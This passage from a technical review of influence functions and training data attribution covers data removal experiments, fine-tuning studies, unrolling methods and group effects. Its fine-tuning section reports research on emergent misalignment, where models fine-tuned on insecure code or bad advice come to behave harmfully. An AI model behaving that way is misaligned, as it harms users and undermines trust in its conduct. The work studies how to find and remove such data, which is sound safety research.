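The results for facts are less certain than those for grammar. Filtering made the model lose only 52 facts on Common Corpus and 261 on Wikipedia, and the precision figures are based only on those facts. The researchers also used one random seed for each training set and searched a sample of about 5 million sentences, so another run could give different lists.

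### Indirect evidence as a cause

When precision is 30%, the other 70% of the high-scoring sentences may still be relevant to the output. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could teach a model that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the high-scoring sentences without the full property had a partial link of this kind. For reflexives, precision was higher in the models trained on less data, perhaps because larger training sets let a model draw on a wider range of evidence.

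The definition of a correct result was also strict for facts, since a sentence counted only if it named both entities. But the filter had also removed sentences that named just one of them, if that entity was fairly rare. So some of the apparent mistakes could have been among the sentences whose removal made the model forget the fact.

A partial link is easy to find after seeing the list, however, and Sindlinger and colleagues didn't retrain without the indirect sentences. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did retrain without such sentences in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They trained five models with 67 million weights on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they used EK-FAC to rank the training sentences, set aside those that matched a handwritten filter for it, and removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained.

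They needed a smooth measure of grammatical preference, because accuracy on a pair of sentences is either right or wrong and gives no useful gradient. They let m be the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, and used the loss

−log[1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)].

This loss is large when the model strongly prefers the wrong sentence and close to zero when it strongly prefers the right one. Its gradient therefore gives most weight to pairs that the model gets wrong or only just gets right.

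The researchers retrained the models from scratch with the same initial weights and data order, then tested them on sentence pairs held out from scoring. For all 15 phenomena and all five models, removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The average extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It was also larger than the loss from removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25.

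The effect was also specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's evidence lowered it by only 0.3, so the removed sentences weren't just good training data in general.

This is some of the strongest evidence that high-scoring examples can be real causes. The proximal Bregman response function describes only small changes near a trained model, but here the ranking identified sentences that mattered when the model was retrained. However, the test provides little evidence about individual scores because it removed a fortieth of the corpus at once. Dai and colleagues also caution that it doesn't show that the scores predict the size of an effect.

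In the five cases with enough direct evidence to try, removing indirect evidence did more damage than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the phenomenon itself. This is less surprising given that the direct sentences removed were chosen at random, while the indirect ones were the highest-scoring, and many direct sentences remained in the corpus.

Which sentences count as indirect evidence also depends on the filter. For one phenomenon involving reflexives, the filter matched only sentences with a relative clause inside the subject. "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" therefore counted as indirect evidence, even though "themselves" agrees with the subject. Some of the indirect evidence was very close to the rule the model had to learn. Across the phenomena where the comparison was possible, the indirect sentences met the filters' structural conditions at a median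 of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences.

The largest losses were generally on phenomena the models had barely learned. On one of them, the original models were right only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. In such cases, removing the sentences may have disrupted a fragile pattern of responses tied to the test's templates rather than knowledge of a grammatical rule.

### Searching fine-tuning data

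Results from fine-tuning seem to conflict. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues reported that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests. They fine-tuned two chat models, each with 7 billion weights, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. In one test, they mixed 20 harmful examples with varying numbers of harmless ones. They then used a harmful answer as the query and checked whether the highest-scoring training example was harmful.

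When half the examples were harmful, the influence methods were right 92.5% to 95% of the time on Llama 2. When only 8% were harmful, their accuracy fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal activations for two texts, was right 97.7% of the time.

Choosing at random would have been right about 8% of the time, so the lowest results suggest a systematic bias. Gradient length is one possible cause. Li and colleagues' formula doesn't scale the gradients, so a few harmless examples with very large gradients could rank highest for many different queries. Chang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they left out scaling. Li and colleagues tested only LiSSA, DataInf and plain gradient products, so their results don't show how EK-FAC would have performed.

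Another weakness of the test is that it assumes the harmful examples had the most influence. A method that looks for similar text has an advantage when researchers use similarity to define the right answer. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. The activation-based selections gave better results on two datasets, but all the methods did equally well on a third, about arithmetic.

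They also made a more fundamental objection, that changes in weights may not reflect changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13, but the first model complied with 0.48% of harmful requests and the second with 90.95%. However, an influence score multiplies the predicted shift in the weights by the query gradient, so it depends on the direction of the shift as well as its length, and two shifts of equal length can have opposite effects on a query.

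In *Concept Influence* (February 2026), Kowal and colleagues got better results by replacing the loss in the query with the strength of a concept inside the model. The loss counts every word in a harmful answer, including many that have nothing to do with why it is harmful. If a is the model's activation at some layer and v is a direction associated with a trait such as "evil", the concept's strength is the dot product v · a. The score then estimates how much a training example strengthens the trait, using the same inverse Hessian as before.

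For one answer about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech, the training data with high ordinary influence scores was about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the data with high concept scores was about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

The researchers also retrained models to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Half of each training set was bad data. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the bad behavior, whether they ranked examples by loss or by concept, and ranking by concept worked better on all four datasets. With insecure code, a model trained on the full set scored about 1 out of 100 for "evil", while one trained on only a high-scoring subset scored about ten times as high.

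This is direct evidence that influence functions can find causes in fine-tuning data, at least for groups of examples. The advantage of concepts is less clear on ordinary data. On a public set of assistant conversations, the best method measured how strongly each example activated the "evil" direction, which requires no gradients. Training on the safest 5% of the examples gave a trait score of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the full set, with no loss of conversational ability. Both scores are very low on a 100-point scale, so the reduction matters less than it may seem.

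The label "harmful" only roughly indicates which examples matter. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, and that the worst examples for one model may not be the worst for another. A method could therefore rank examples correctly by their effect and still look inaccurate when tested against the labels.

A shared topic can be just as misleading. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced features linked to misalignment back to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not produce misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. The documents might still have mattered during pretraining, which this experiment didn't test.

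There is also less evidence that using curvature is worth the effort in fine-tuning. Sindlinger and colleagues report that in *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (Jaburi, Paulo and colleagues, 2025), EK-FAC and plain gradient similarity often matched.

### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

Removing half-hidden bad data is an unusually favorable test for influence functions, because a large group of examples push the model in the same direction. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a more ordinary case by looking for the examples that taught four models to decline questions with no reliable answer. For each model, they used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data from each end of the ranking, then retrained the model after deleting those examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting their answers.

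Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers had much larger and more lasting effects, and usually worked better on the selected examples than on random ones.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers studied refusals of harmful requests in one model. On the HarmBench safety test, where higher is safer, the model scored 0.841 before any changes:

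| Change to the training data | Highest-scoring examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite the answers as refusals | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the answers as compliance | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting these examples did not lower safety more than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight did not raise it, so the scores failed to predict the effects of reweighting. Rewriting the answers to comply with the requests did far more damage when the examples were chosen by influence score than when they were chosen at random. On another safety test, however, the selection method hardly mattered, as the same change lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334 with selected examples and to 0.346 with random ones.

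Luo and colleagues concluded that influence scores find good places to intervene even when reweighting has little effect. The result is useful and suggests that the scores find relevant examples, but it doesn't show that the original examples were responsible for the behavior. Many of them were about unanswerable questions, and changing the answer to one such question is an obvious way to change how a model handles similar ones.

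In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee also found that filtering the fine-tuning data often did very little to remove habits such as using bold text or presenting both sides of an issue. But one reader of their post reported that, in a quick replication, removing the bold formatting from the right examples did help.

### How far the methods agree

The choice of method would matter less if several methods gave the same ranking. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared how 12 methods ranked 1,000 training documents for each of 35 models fine-tuned with LoRA. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models, or shared words.

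Agreement between these families was low. For instance, the rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. This held across models. The study didn't retrain any models to test the rankings, so it can't show which family was right.

Even gradient methods with and without the Hessian had almost no rank correlation with each other on average. Schoenegger and Roth still concluded that these methods often agree about which of two documents is more important. They based this on a small regression, fitted separately for each query, that predicted one method's choices from the other's scores.

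That conclusion needs caution because the regression can use a negative weight. With only one input, it can therefore be highly accurate whether the two methods agree or disagree on most pairs. High accuracy and an average correlation near zero could mean that the methods agree on some queries and give nearly opposite rankings on others.

### Why pretraining and fine-tuning give different results

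None of these studies ran the same test on both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the reasons for the differences are partly guesswork. One likely reason is the number of examples that teach the same thing. When half of a fine-tuning set is bad advice, thousands of examples may push the weights in a similar direction, and even a crude comparison can detect it. In pretraining, a model's knowledge of a single fact may depend on a few sentences among millions, and their effects are mixed with those of every other text that mentions the same names.

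Curvature may also matter less with LoRA. Li and colleagues argue that the Hessian of these models has few directions of high curvature, so damping dominates in the other directions. The score is then almost the same as a plain dot product, as in Bao and colleagues' test with heavy damping. During pretraining, curvatures may vary far more, and correcting for them can change the ranking. But Schoenegger and Roth found a near-zero correlation between gradient methods with and without the Hessian, which is a reason to doubt that this explanation holds for every fine-tuned model.

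The experiments also started from different models. Dai and colleagues, like Sindlinger and colleagues, trained their models from scratch, so removing the right sentences could leave a model without the evidence it needed. Fine-tuning starts from a model that may already be able to refuse a request or use bold text. If so, deleting the examples that encourage the behavior won't remove what the model learned in pretraining, and the remaining examples may be enough to produce it. A score can then correctly predict the effect of giving an example slightly more or less weight, even if deleting a whole group of such examples changes very little.

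## Effects that depend on chance, on the course of training and on groups

The standard influence score uses the final weights of one training run and treats each example separately. But a second run with a different random seed can give a different score, an example can help early in training and hurt later, and two examples that contain the same information can each look unimportant. Researchers have developed methods for each of these problems, but have tested most of these methods only on fairly small models.

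### A distribution of models

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues treat the model from each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and ask how removing a training example would change that distribution. Most earlier work treated the variation between runs as a nuisance to average away.

Removing a training example can change the predictions of individual runs without changing their average. Suppose every run on the full data predicts 5 for some input, but without a certain example half the runs predict 3 and half predict 7. The average is still 5, so a method that uses only averages would give the example a score of zero. But the variance rises from 0 to 4, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the old predictions must move to become the new ones, is 2. The linear datamodeling score can't measure whether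 a method detects such changes, because it compares only average outputs.

In a small regression task, removing one example shifted the average prediction the most, but removing a different one changed the distribution of predictions more, because it made them much more uncertain.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues predict the new distribution without retraining. They train several models on the full data and shift each one by its estimated response to the removal. For a network that predicts the strength of concrete, the shifted models resembled the retrained ones more closely than the original models did. On MNIST, the researchers used influence functions to find examples whose removal would reduce the variance of an output while barely changing its average, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

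The researchers also proved a result justifying this use of influence functions. The proof assumes that training ends at each possible setting of the weights with a probability that falls exponentially as the loss rises. In the limit where nearly all the probability lies at the lowest loss, shifting each model by the influence formula is close to the best way to turn the old distribution into the new one. This holds even if the loss isn't convex and has many equally good minima.

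The shifted models all stay near where they started, so the method would miss the change if removing an example made training more likely to end in a different valley of the loss. The proof rules out such a change by assuming that all the best models fit the removed example equally well. The distributional approach helps separate real effects from chance, but it doesn't remove the warm-start gap, the difference between retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained weights. The demonstrations also used only small networks.

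### Sampling weights near the trained model

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, also used a distribution, but to avoid inverting the Hessian. Their method samples many settings of the weights close to the trained ones and records the losses on a training example and on the query for each setting. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, training on the example probably helps with the query. The score is the covariance of the two losses, the average product of their deviations from their means.

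The method samples a setting θ with probability proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²),

where θₛ are the trained weights and γ controls how close the samples stay to them. Counting example z slightly more, by an amount ε, multiplies this expression by exp(−ε L(z, θ)), which makes settings that fit z badly less likely. Differentiating the average query loss with respect to ε gives exactly minus the covariance. A positive covariance therefore means that the example makes the queried output more likely.

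In the model that learns one number from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the sampled weights without the γ term follow a bell curve with mean 4 and variance 1/5. The covariance between the loss on the 10 and the loss on a query at 5 is 1.22. The usual influence formula gives 1.2 for the rise in query loss from removing the 10, and the extra 0.02 comes from the curvature of the two losses. The actual rise was 2.625. The new score includes some higher-order effects of moving the weights, but it still treats removing an example as a tiny change.

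For a neural network, Kreer and colleagues draw the samples by repeatedly taking a gradient step on a small batch, pulling the weights back toward their trained values, and adding random noise. For each sample, they compute the loss on every candidate example and query, which requires a forward pass for each but no gradients.

Kreer and colleagues tested the scores by retraining ResNet-9, which has about 2 million weights, on subsets of CIFAR-10. Their method roughly matched EK-FAC, doing slightly worse on larger sets of training images and slightly better on smaller ones. Both methods beat TRAK and gradient similarity, and EK-FAC was about five times faster than the new method. When they fine-tuned a language model with 14 million weights, their method did worse than EK-FAC, which they attributed to the difficulty of sampling a language model's weights.

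The speed comparison reversed for large language models. With 400 training sequences, 18 queries and 2,000 samples, the new method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models tested, mainly because it has no curvature matrices to fit. It also scores every pair of tokens without extra computation. But to search a pretraining corpus, it would need 2,000 forward passes per sequence, while EK-FAC needs only one gradient. Kreer and colleagues themselves recommend methods like EK-FAC for large searches with many queries.

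This approach avoids the inverse-Hessian calculation and doesn't require training to have reached a minimum. However, it takes all its samples from around a single trained model, so we can learn little from them about what another seed would have produced. The result also depends on γ and other settings that researchers don't yet know how to choose. The speed tests used models with billions of weights, but the published comparisons with retraining used models with at most 14 million.

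### Following an example through two steps

Unrolled differentiation, or unrolling, calculates how a small change in an example's weight would have affected each step of training. Two steps of gradient descent are enough to show how it works. Let w₀ be the initial weights, η the step size, and ε the extra weight on example z. Then

w₁ = w₀ − η[∇R(w₀) + ε ∇L(z, w₀)]

w₂ = w₁ − η[∇R(w₁) + ε ∇L(z, w₁)].

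Write g₀ and g₁ for the example's gradients at w₀ and w₁. A small ε shifts w₁ by −ηε g₀. It affects w₂ in two ways. The second step uses the example again, which adds −ηε g₁. The second step also starts from a different place, and because the slope there is different too, it multiplies the earlier shift by I − ηH₁, where H₁ is the Hessian at w₁. Together,

shift in w₂ ≈ −ηε[(I − ηH₁)g₀ + g₁].

In the five-number example, training starts from 0 with a step size of 0.25, and the weight moves to 1 and then to 1.75. The gradients for the 10 are −10 and −9, and the Hessian is 1, so the bracket is 0.75 × (−10) − 9 = −16.5. Setting ε to −1/5 gives an estimated shift of −0.825. Rerunning the two steps without the 10, with the same step size and still dividing by five, ends at 0.9, an actual shift of −0.85. The influence formula, applied at 1.75, gives −1.65. This is almost twice the actual shift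 because the formula estimates the shift after training has converged, and this run stopped after two steps.

After many steps near a minimum, the bracket becomes the same geometric series that LiSSA uses, and multiplying it by η gives H⁻¹g. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved a general version of this result for networks trained on random batches with shrinking step sizes. If a run approaches a local minimum and some further conditions hold, the unrolled estimate converges to the influence formula plus a part that lies in flat directions and depends on the run's history. On the concrete data, the correlation between the two estimates reached about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions had little effect.

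This gives influence functions a justification that doesn't require a convex loss. But unrolling, like the influence formula, takes a derivative at the training point's full weight, so it can also underestimate the effect of removing the point. In the earlier two-weight example, removing a point should lower b from 0.9 to 0, but the formula predicted that b would fall only to 0.8. Unrolling predicts about 0.67 if the steps are small, because it counts the large gradients early in training. With longer training, its estimate of the point's effect also shrinks toward zero.

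### Unrolling in segments

A training run can be unrolled forward or backward. Forward unrolling follows the effect of a single training example, and the result can be applied to any query. Backward unrolling starts from a query and scores all the training examples at once, but it requires the weights from every step in reverse order, and storing them takes far too much memory for a large model. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, knew of no exact unrolling on a model with more than 300,000 weights.

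Their method, SOURCE, needs only a handful of saved checkpoints. It divides training into segments and assumes that the average gradient and curvature stay constant within each one. In a direction with curvature h, a segment whose step sizes add up to s then multiplies the gradient by

(1 − e^(−sh)) / h.

In steep directions this multiplier is close to 1/h, as in the influence formula. In flat directions it is close to s, because training ends before the weights can move further. With s = 10, curvatures of 4 and 0.01 give multipliers of 0.25 and 9.5. Damping of 0.1 gives almost the same values, 0.24 and 9. An ordinary damped influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with one segment, and the damping value, 1/s, follows from the theory.

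Later segments can erase the shifts caused by earlier ones. Each later segment multiplies an existing shift by e^(−sh), so with s = 10 about 90% of the shift remains in the flat direction and almost none in the steep one. This lets SOURCE estimate how data from an early stage of training affects a model later trained on other data.

The researchers tested SOURCE on models with 560,000 to 120 million weights, using EK-FAC for the curvature, six checkpoints and usually three segments. Using a single training run, SOURCE had a higher linear datamodeling score than influence functions, TRAK or TracIn, a method that adds up gradient products over checkpoints. When they averaged attribution scores over ten runs, SOURCE still scored highest on every task except ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. But when they removed only one example, the correlation with retraining dropped sharply for every method.

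SOURCE was especially useful where the influence formula's assumptions clearly fail. In one test, the networks made only three passes through data with many wrong labels or values. Influence functions did worse than TracIn there, and SOURCE did best. SOURCE also did well at finding the effects of the first dataset on image classifiers that were trained on one dataset and then another.

With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC. A version that averages the weights within each segment takes three times as much. It largely closes the non-convergence gap, and narrows the warm-start gap where slightly reweighting an example reveals its effect. The evidence for this covers models up to the 120-million-weight GPT-2.

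### Repeating the same run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed chance from the target instead of averaging over it. They fixed the initial weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that retraining on the same data always gives the same model. They then predicted how this model would have turned out with different data. Any difference between two runs comes from the data, so a perfect prediction is possible in principle.

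MAGIC differentiates backward through every training step without approximating the curvature. It uses the REPLAY algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which saves only some of the intermediate models as checkpoints. *GUILD* (2026), a paper on collecting data for imitation learning, explains that REPLAY rebuilds any other model it needs by repeating the updates from the most recent checkpoint. For T training steps, the number of models in memory grows only as log T, but REPLAY needs about T log T extra steps.

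Ilyas and Engstrom retrained models after removing random 1% subsets of the training data. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96, while existing methods reached about 0.25. For the language model Gemma-2B, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also correctly predicted the size of the changes, while predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were off by at least a factor of ten.

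This is strong evidence that a first-order estimate can predict retraining in a deep network, but the conditions were favorable. The retrained models shared every random choice with the original. TRAK and EK-FAC aren't designed to predict effects specific to a single run, so some of their poor performance probably reflects being tested on a different target. Gemma-2B was also already pretrained and was only fine-tuned with LoRA. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of data removed rose to 20%, as expected of a first-order approximation.

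Training also has to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weight of the data cause only small changes in the derivative. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom note that finding a suitable variation can take work. A simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't measure the influence of the data used in those steps. Someone who downloads a finished model can't use MAGIC on it unless they can repeat its training.

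MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation per query as training the model. One query on CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But a hundred queries with MAGIC would take as much computation as 300 to 500 training runs, whereas the computation for TRAK and EK-FAC stays roughly constant as queries are added. Even one MAGIC query about a large model's pretraining would take several times as much computation as the pretraining. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to make predictions for many queries together.

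MAGIC eliminates solver error and closes the non-convergence gap. It also closes much of the warm-start gap, because it predicts the result of retraining from the original starting point. However, the evidence for full training from random or nearly random weights comes from a small image classifier.

### Errors that build up during training

Most unrolling methods are less exact than MAGIC. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, investigated where these methods' errors come from. They used a narrow target, the effect of leaving one example out of a single training update and then continuing training as before.

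One major source of error was the optimizer. Most unrolling formulas assume plain gradient descent, in which each update is proportional to the current gradient. Language models usually train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, and uses both to set the size of each update. Leaving out an example therefore also affects later updates through these averages. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula that includes this effect. The table compares the two formulas' Spearman correlations with the results of retraining, at the highest and lowest learning rates tested. (The learning rate controls the size of each update.)

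| Model | Learning rate | Gradient descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
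| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped in every case, but the learning rate often had a larger effect. For the fully connected network, most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation. Each training step adds a small error, which is larger when the learning rate is high, and these errors accumulate until training ends. This fits Schioppa and colleagues' finding that influence scores are predictive for only a limited number of further training steps.

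MAGIC's much higher scores don't necessarily conflict with these results. MAGIC requires smooth training and uses exact derivatives, while Deng and colleagues built on a method that approximates the curvature. MAGIC's tests also removed many examples from the entire training run, which probably has a larger and more predictable effect than leaving one example out of one update.

Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. These estimates correlated with the true errors at between 0.83 and 0.89, so they could help users identify which scores to distrust. When the team used the scores to select training data, looking only a few steps ahead often worked as well as, or better than, looking to the end of training.

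The AdamW formula reduces an error caused by assuming the wrong training procedure. This error isn't one of the five differences in the 2022 analysis. The evidence covers models with up to about a billion weights, but it covers the largest model only during fine-tuning.

### Examples that help and then hurt

Unrolling adds up a training example's effects over a whole training run. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argued in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that this total can hide how the example affected each stage, because the example's influence can change sign between stages.

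The first experiment used a small linear network that learns the features of plants and animals. It learns broad categories before narrow ones, first separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and later dogs from cats. Early on, training on the dog helps the network learn about the sparrow because both are animals. When the network starts to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog worsens its predictions about the sparrow. The influence peaks as the network learns each new distinction.

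The researchers found a similar pattern when they retrained without the dog and tracked the loss throughout training. They also removed examples for only short periods, and the effect was largest when they removed them at the predicted peak. The change in sign is therefore a real effect in this network, not just a flaw in the scores.

They then applied the local Bayesian influence function to checkpoints from the Pythia language models, grouping tokens by type. Opening and closing brackets helped the model predict each other very early in training, but soon had the opposite effect. For tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, their influence on each other grew after about 128 steps, peaked at around 30,000 steps and then fell. Earlier research had found that the circuit for continuing such patterns develops on a similar schedule.

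The evidence from Pythia is weaker because the researchers didn't retrain those models. But in a separate experiment on a small language model, they gave repeated patterns more weight just as the circuit began to form. This sped up its formation much more than giving them more weight earlier did.

Whether cancellation is a problem depends on the question. Suppose an example lowers the query loss by 5 units early in training and raises it by 5 later. The total of zero is correct if the question is how the final model would differ without the example, but misleading if the question is which data taught the model a skill. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the total may still be accurate. Their method adds information about when an example mattered, but it doesn't close any of the gaps between influence estimates and retraining.

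### Two copies of one example

Adding up influence scores to estimate a group's effect can fail badly when the examples are redundant. Suppose two identical training examples are the only ones that depend on a weight b. Each has the loss ½(b − 1)², and a small penalty, 0.05b², pulls b toward zero. Minimizing the two losses plus the penalty gives b = 0.952.

| Examples removed | Actual change in b | Influence estimate |
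|---|---|---|
| One copy | −0.043 | −0.023 |
| Both copies | −0.952 | −0.045 |

Removing one copy does little because the other still keeps b close to 1. Removing both leaves only the penalty, and b falls to zero. The true effects of the two single removals add up to −0.087, still less than a tenth of the joint effect. Even perfect single-example scores would therefore greatly underestimate the effect of removing both copies. The same might happen with Tolstoy's line about families, which is often quoted.

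Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derived a correction for identical examples in a linear classifier. For k copies, a Newton step changes the prediction by

(sum of the influence estimates) / (1 − kc),

where c is the share of the curvature in the example's direction that one copy contributes. The same formula applies to b. Here c is 1/2.1, or 0.476, so for two copies the divisor is 0.048 and the corrected estimate is −0.952, the exact answer. If many other examples provide curvature in the same direction, c is small and the plain sum is accurate.

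Koh and colleagues then fitted logistic regressions to five real datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Many of the groups were chosen to be coherent, such as examples with similar features or with strong influence on the same query. The summed estimates were often far smaller than the actual effects, but they ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between the two.

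The ranking was also fairly accurate for groups that arose naturally. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the correlation between the workers' estimated and actual effects was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the type of text. The number of examples a worker had written didn't predict how much those examples helped.

Koh and colleagues could not fully explain why the rankings were so good. They constructed artificial datasets in which the sum had the wrong sign or had little correlation with the Newton estimate, so the good rankings must depend on some property of real data. The result shows that additive scores can be useful for comparing groups in a convex model, but not for predicting the size of a group's effect. Koh and colleagues left open whether it also holds for neural networks.

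### Correcting the sum

Including the next term of the approximation can improve the estimate. For identical examples, 1/(1 − kc) equals 1 + kc + (kc)² and so on. The ordinary sum keeps only the 1, and a second-order estimate also keeps kc. If kc is 0.1, this raises the estimate from 90% to 99% of the corrected value. For the two copies above, it raises the estimated fall in b only from 0.045 to 0.089, while the true fall is 0.952. Basu, You and Feizi developed second-order influence functions for groups in 2019 and found that, for linear models, these functions improved the correlation with retraining across different sizes and types of groups. The extra term reduces linearization error, but the estimate is still poor when a group provides almost all the evidence for something.

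The influence scores of a group's members can sum to nearly zero because none of the members matters, or because large positive and negative effects cancel. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) proposed also measuring how much the members' scores vary, and found that the sum tended to be less accurate for groups whose scores varied more.

They also developed a better estimate. The method divides the group into clusters of examples that push the weights in similar directions, then adjusts how far the model moves along each cluster's direction to account for the curvature lost when the group is removed. The two copies of one example share a single direction, and the method gives the exact answer of −0.952. In a large network it takes less computation than a full Newton step because it searches only a few directions, although it still has to compute the group's curvature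 along them.

The tests used a logistic regression, a small network on MNIST and ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with 100 random groups for each fraction of the data removed. The new method predicted changes in query loss better than the plain sum. But the predictions were compared with the PBRF rather than with actual retraining, so the results show that the method reduces linearization error but don't address the three larger gaps. Random groups are also unlikely to contain every copy of the same information, so the tests don't cover the cases where adding up scores fails most badly.
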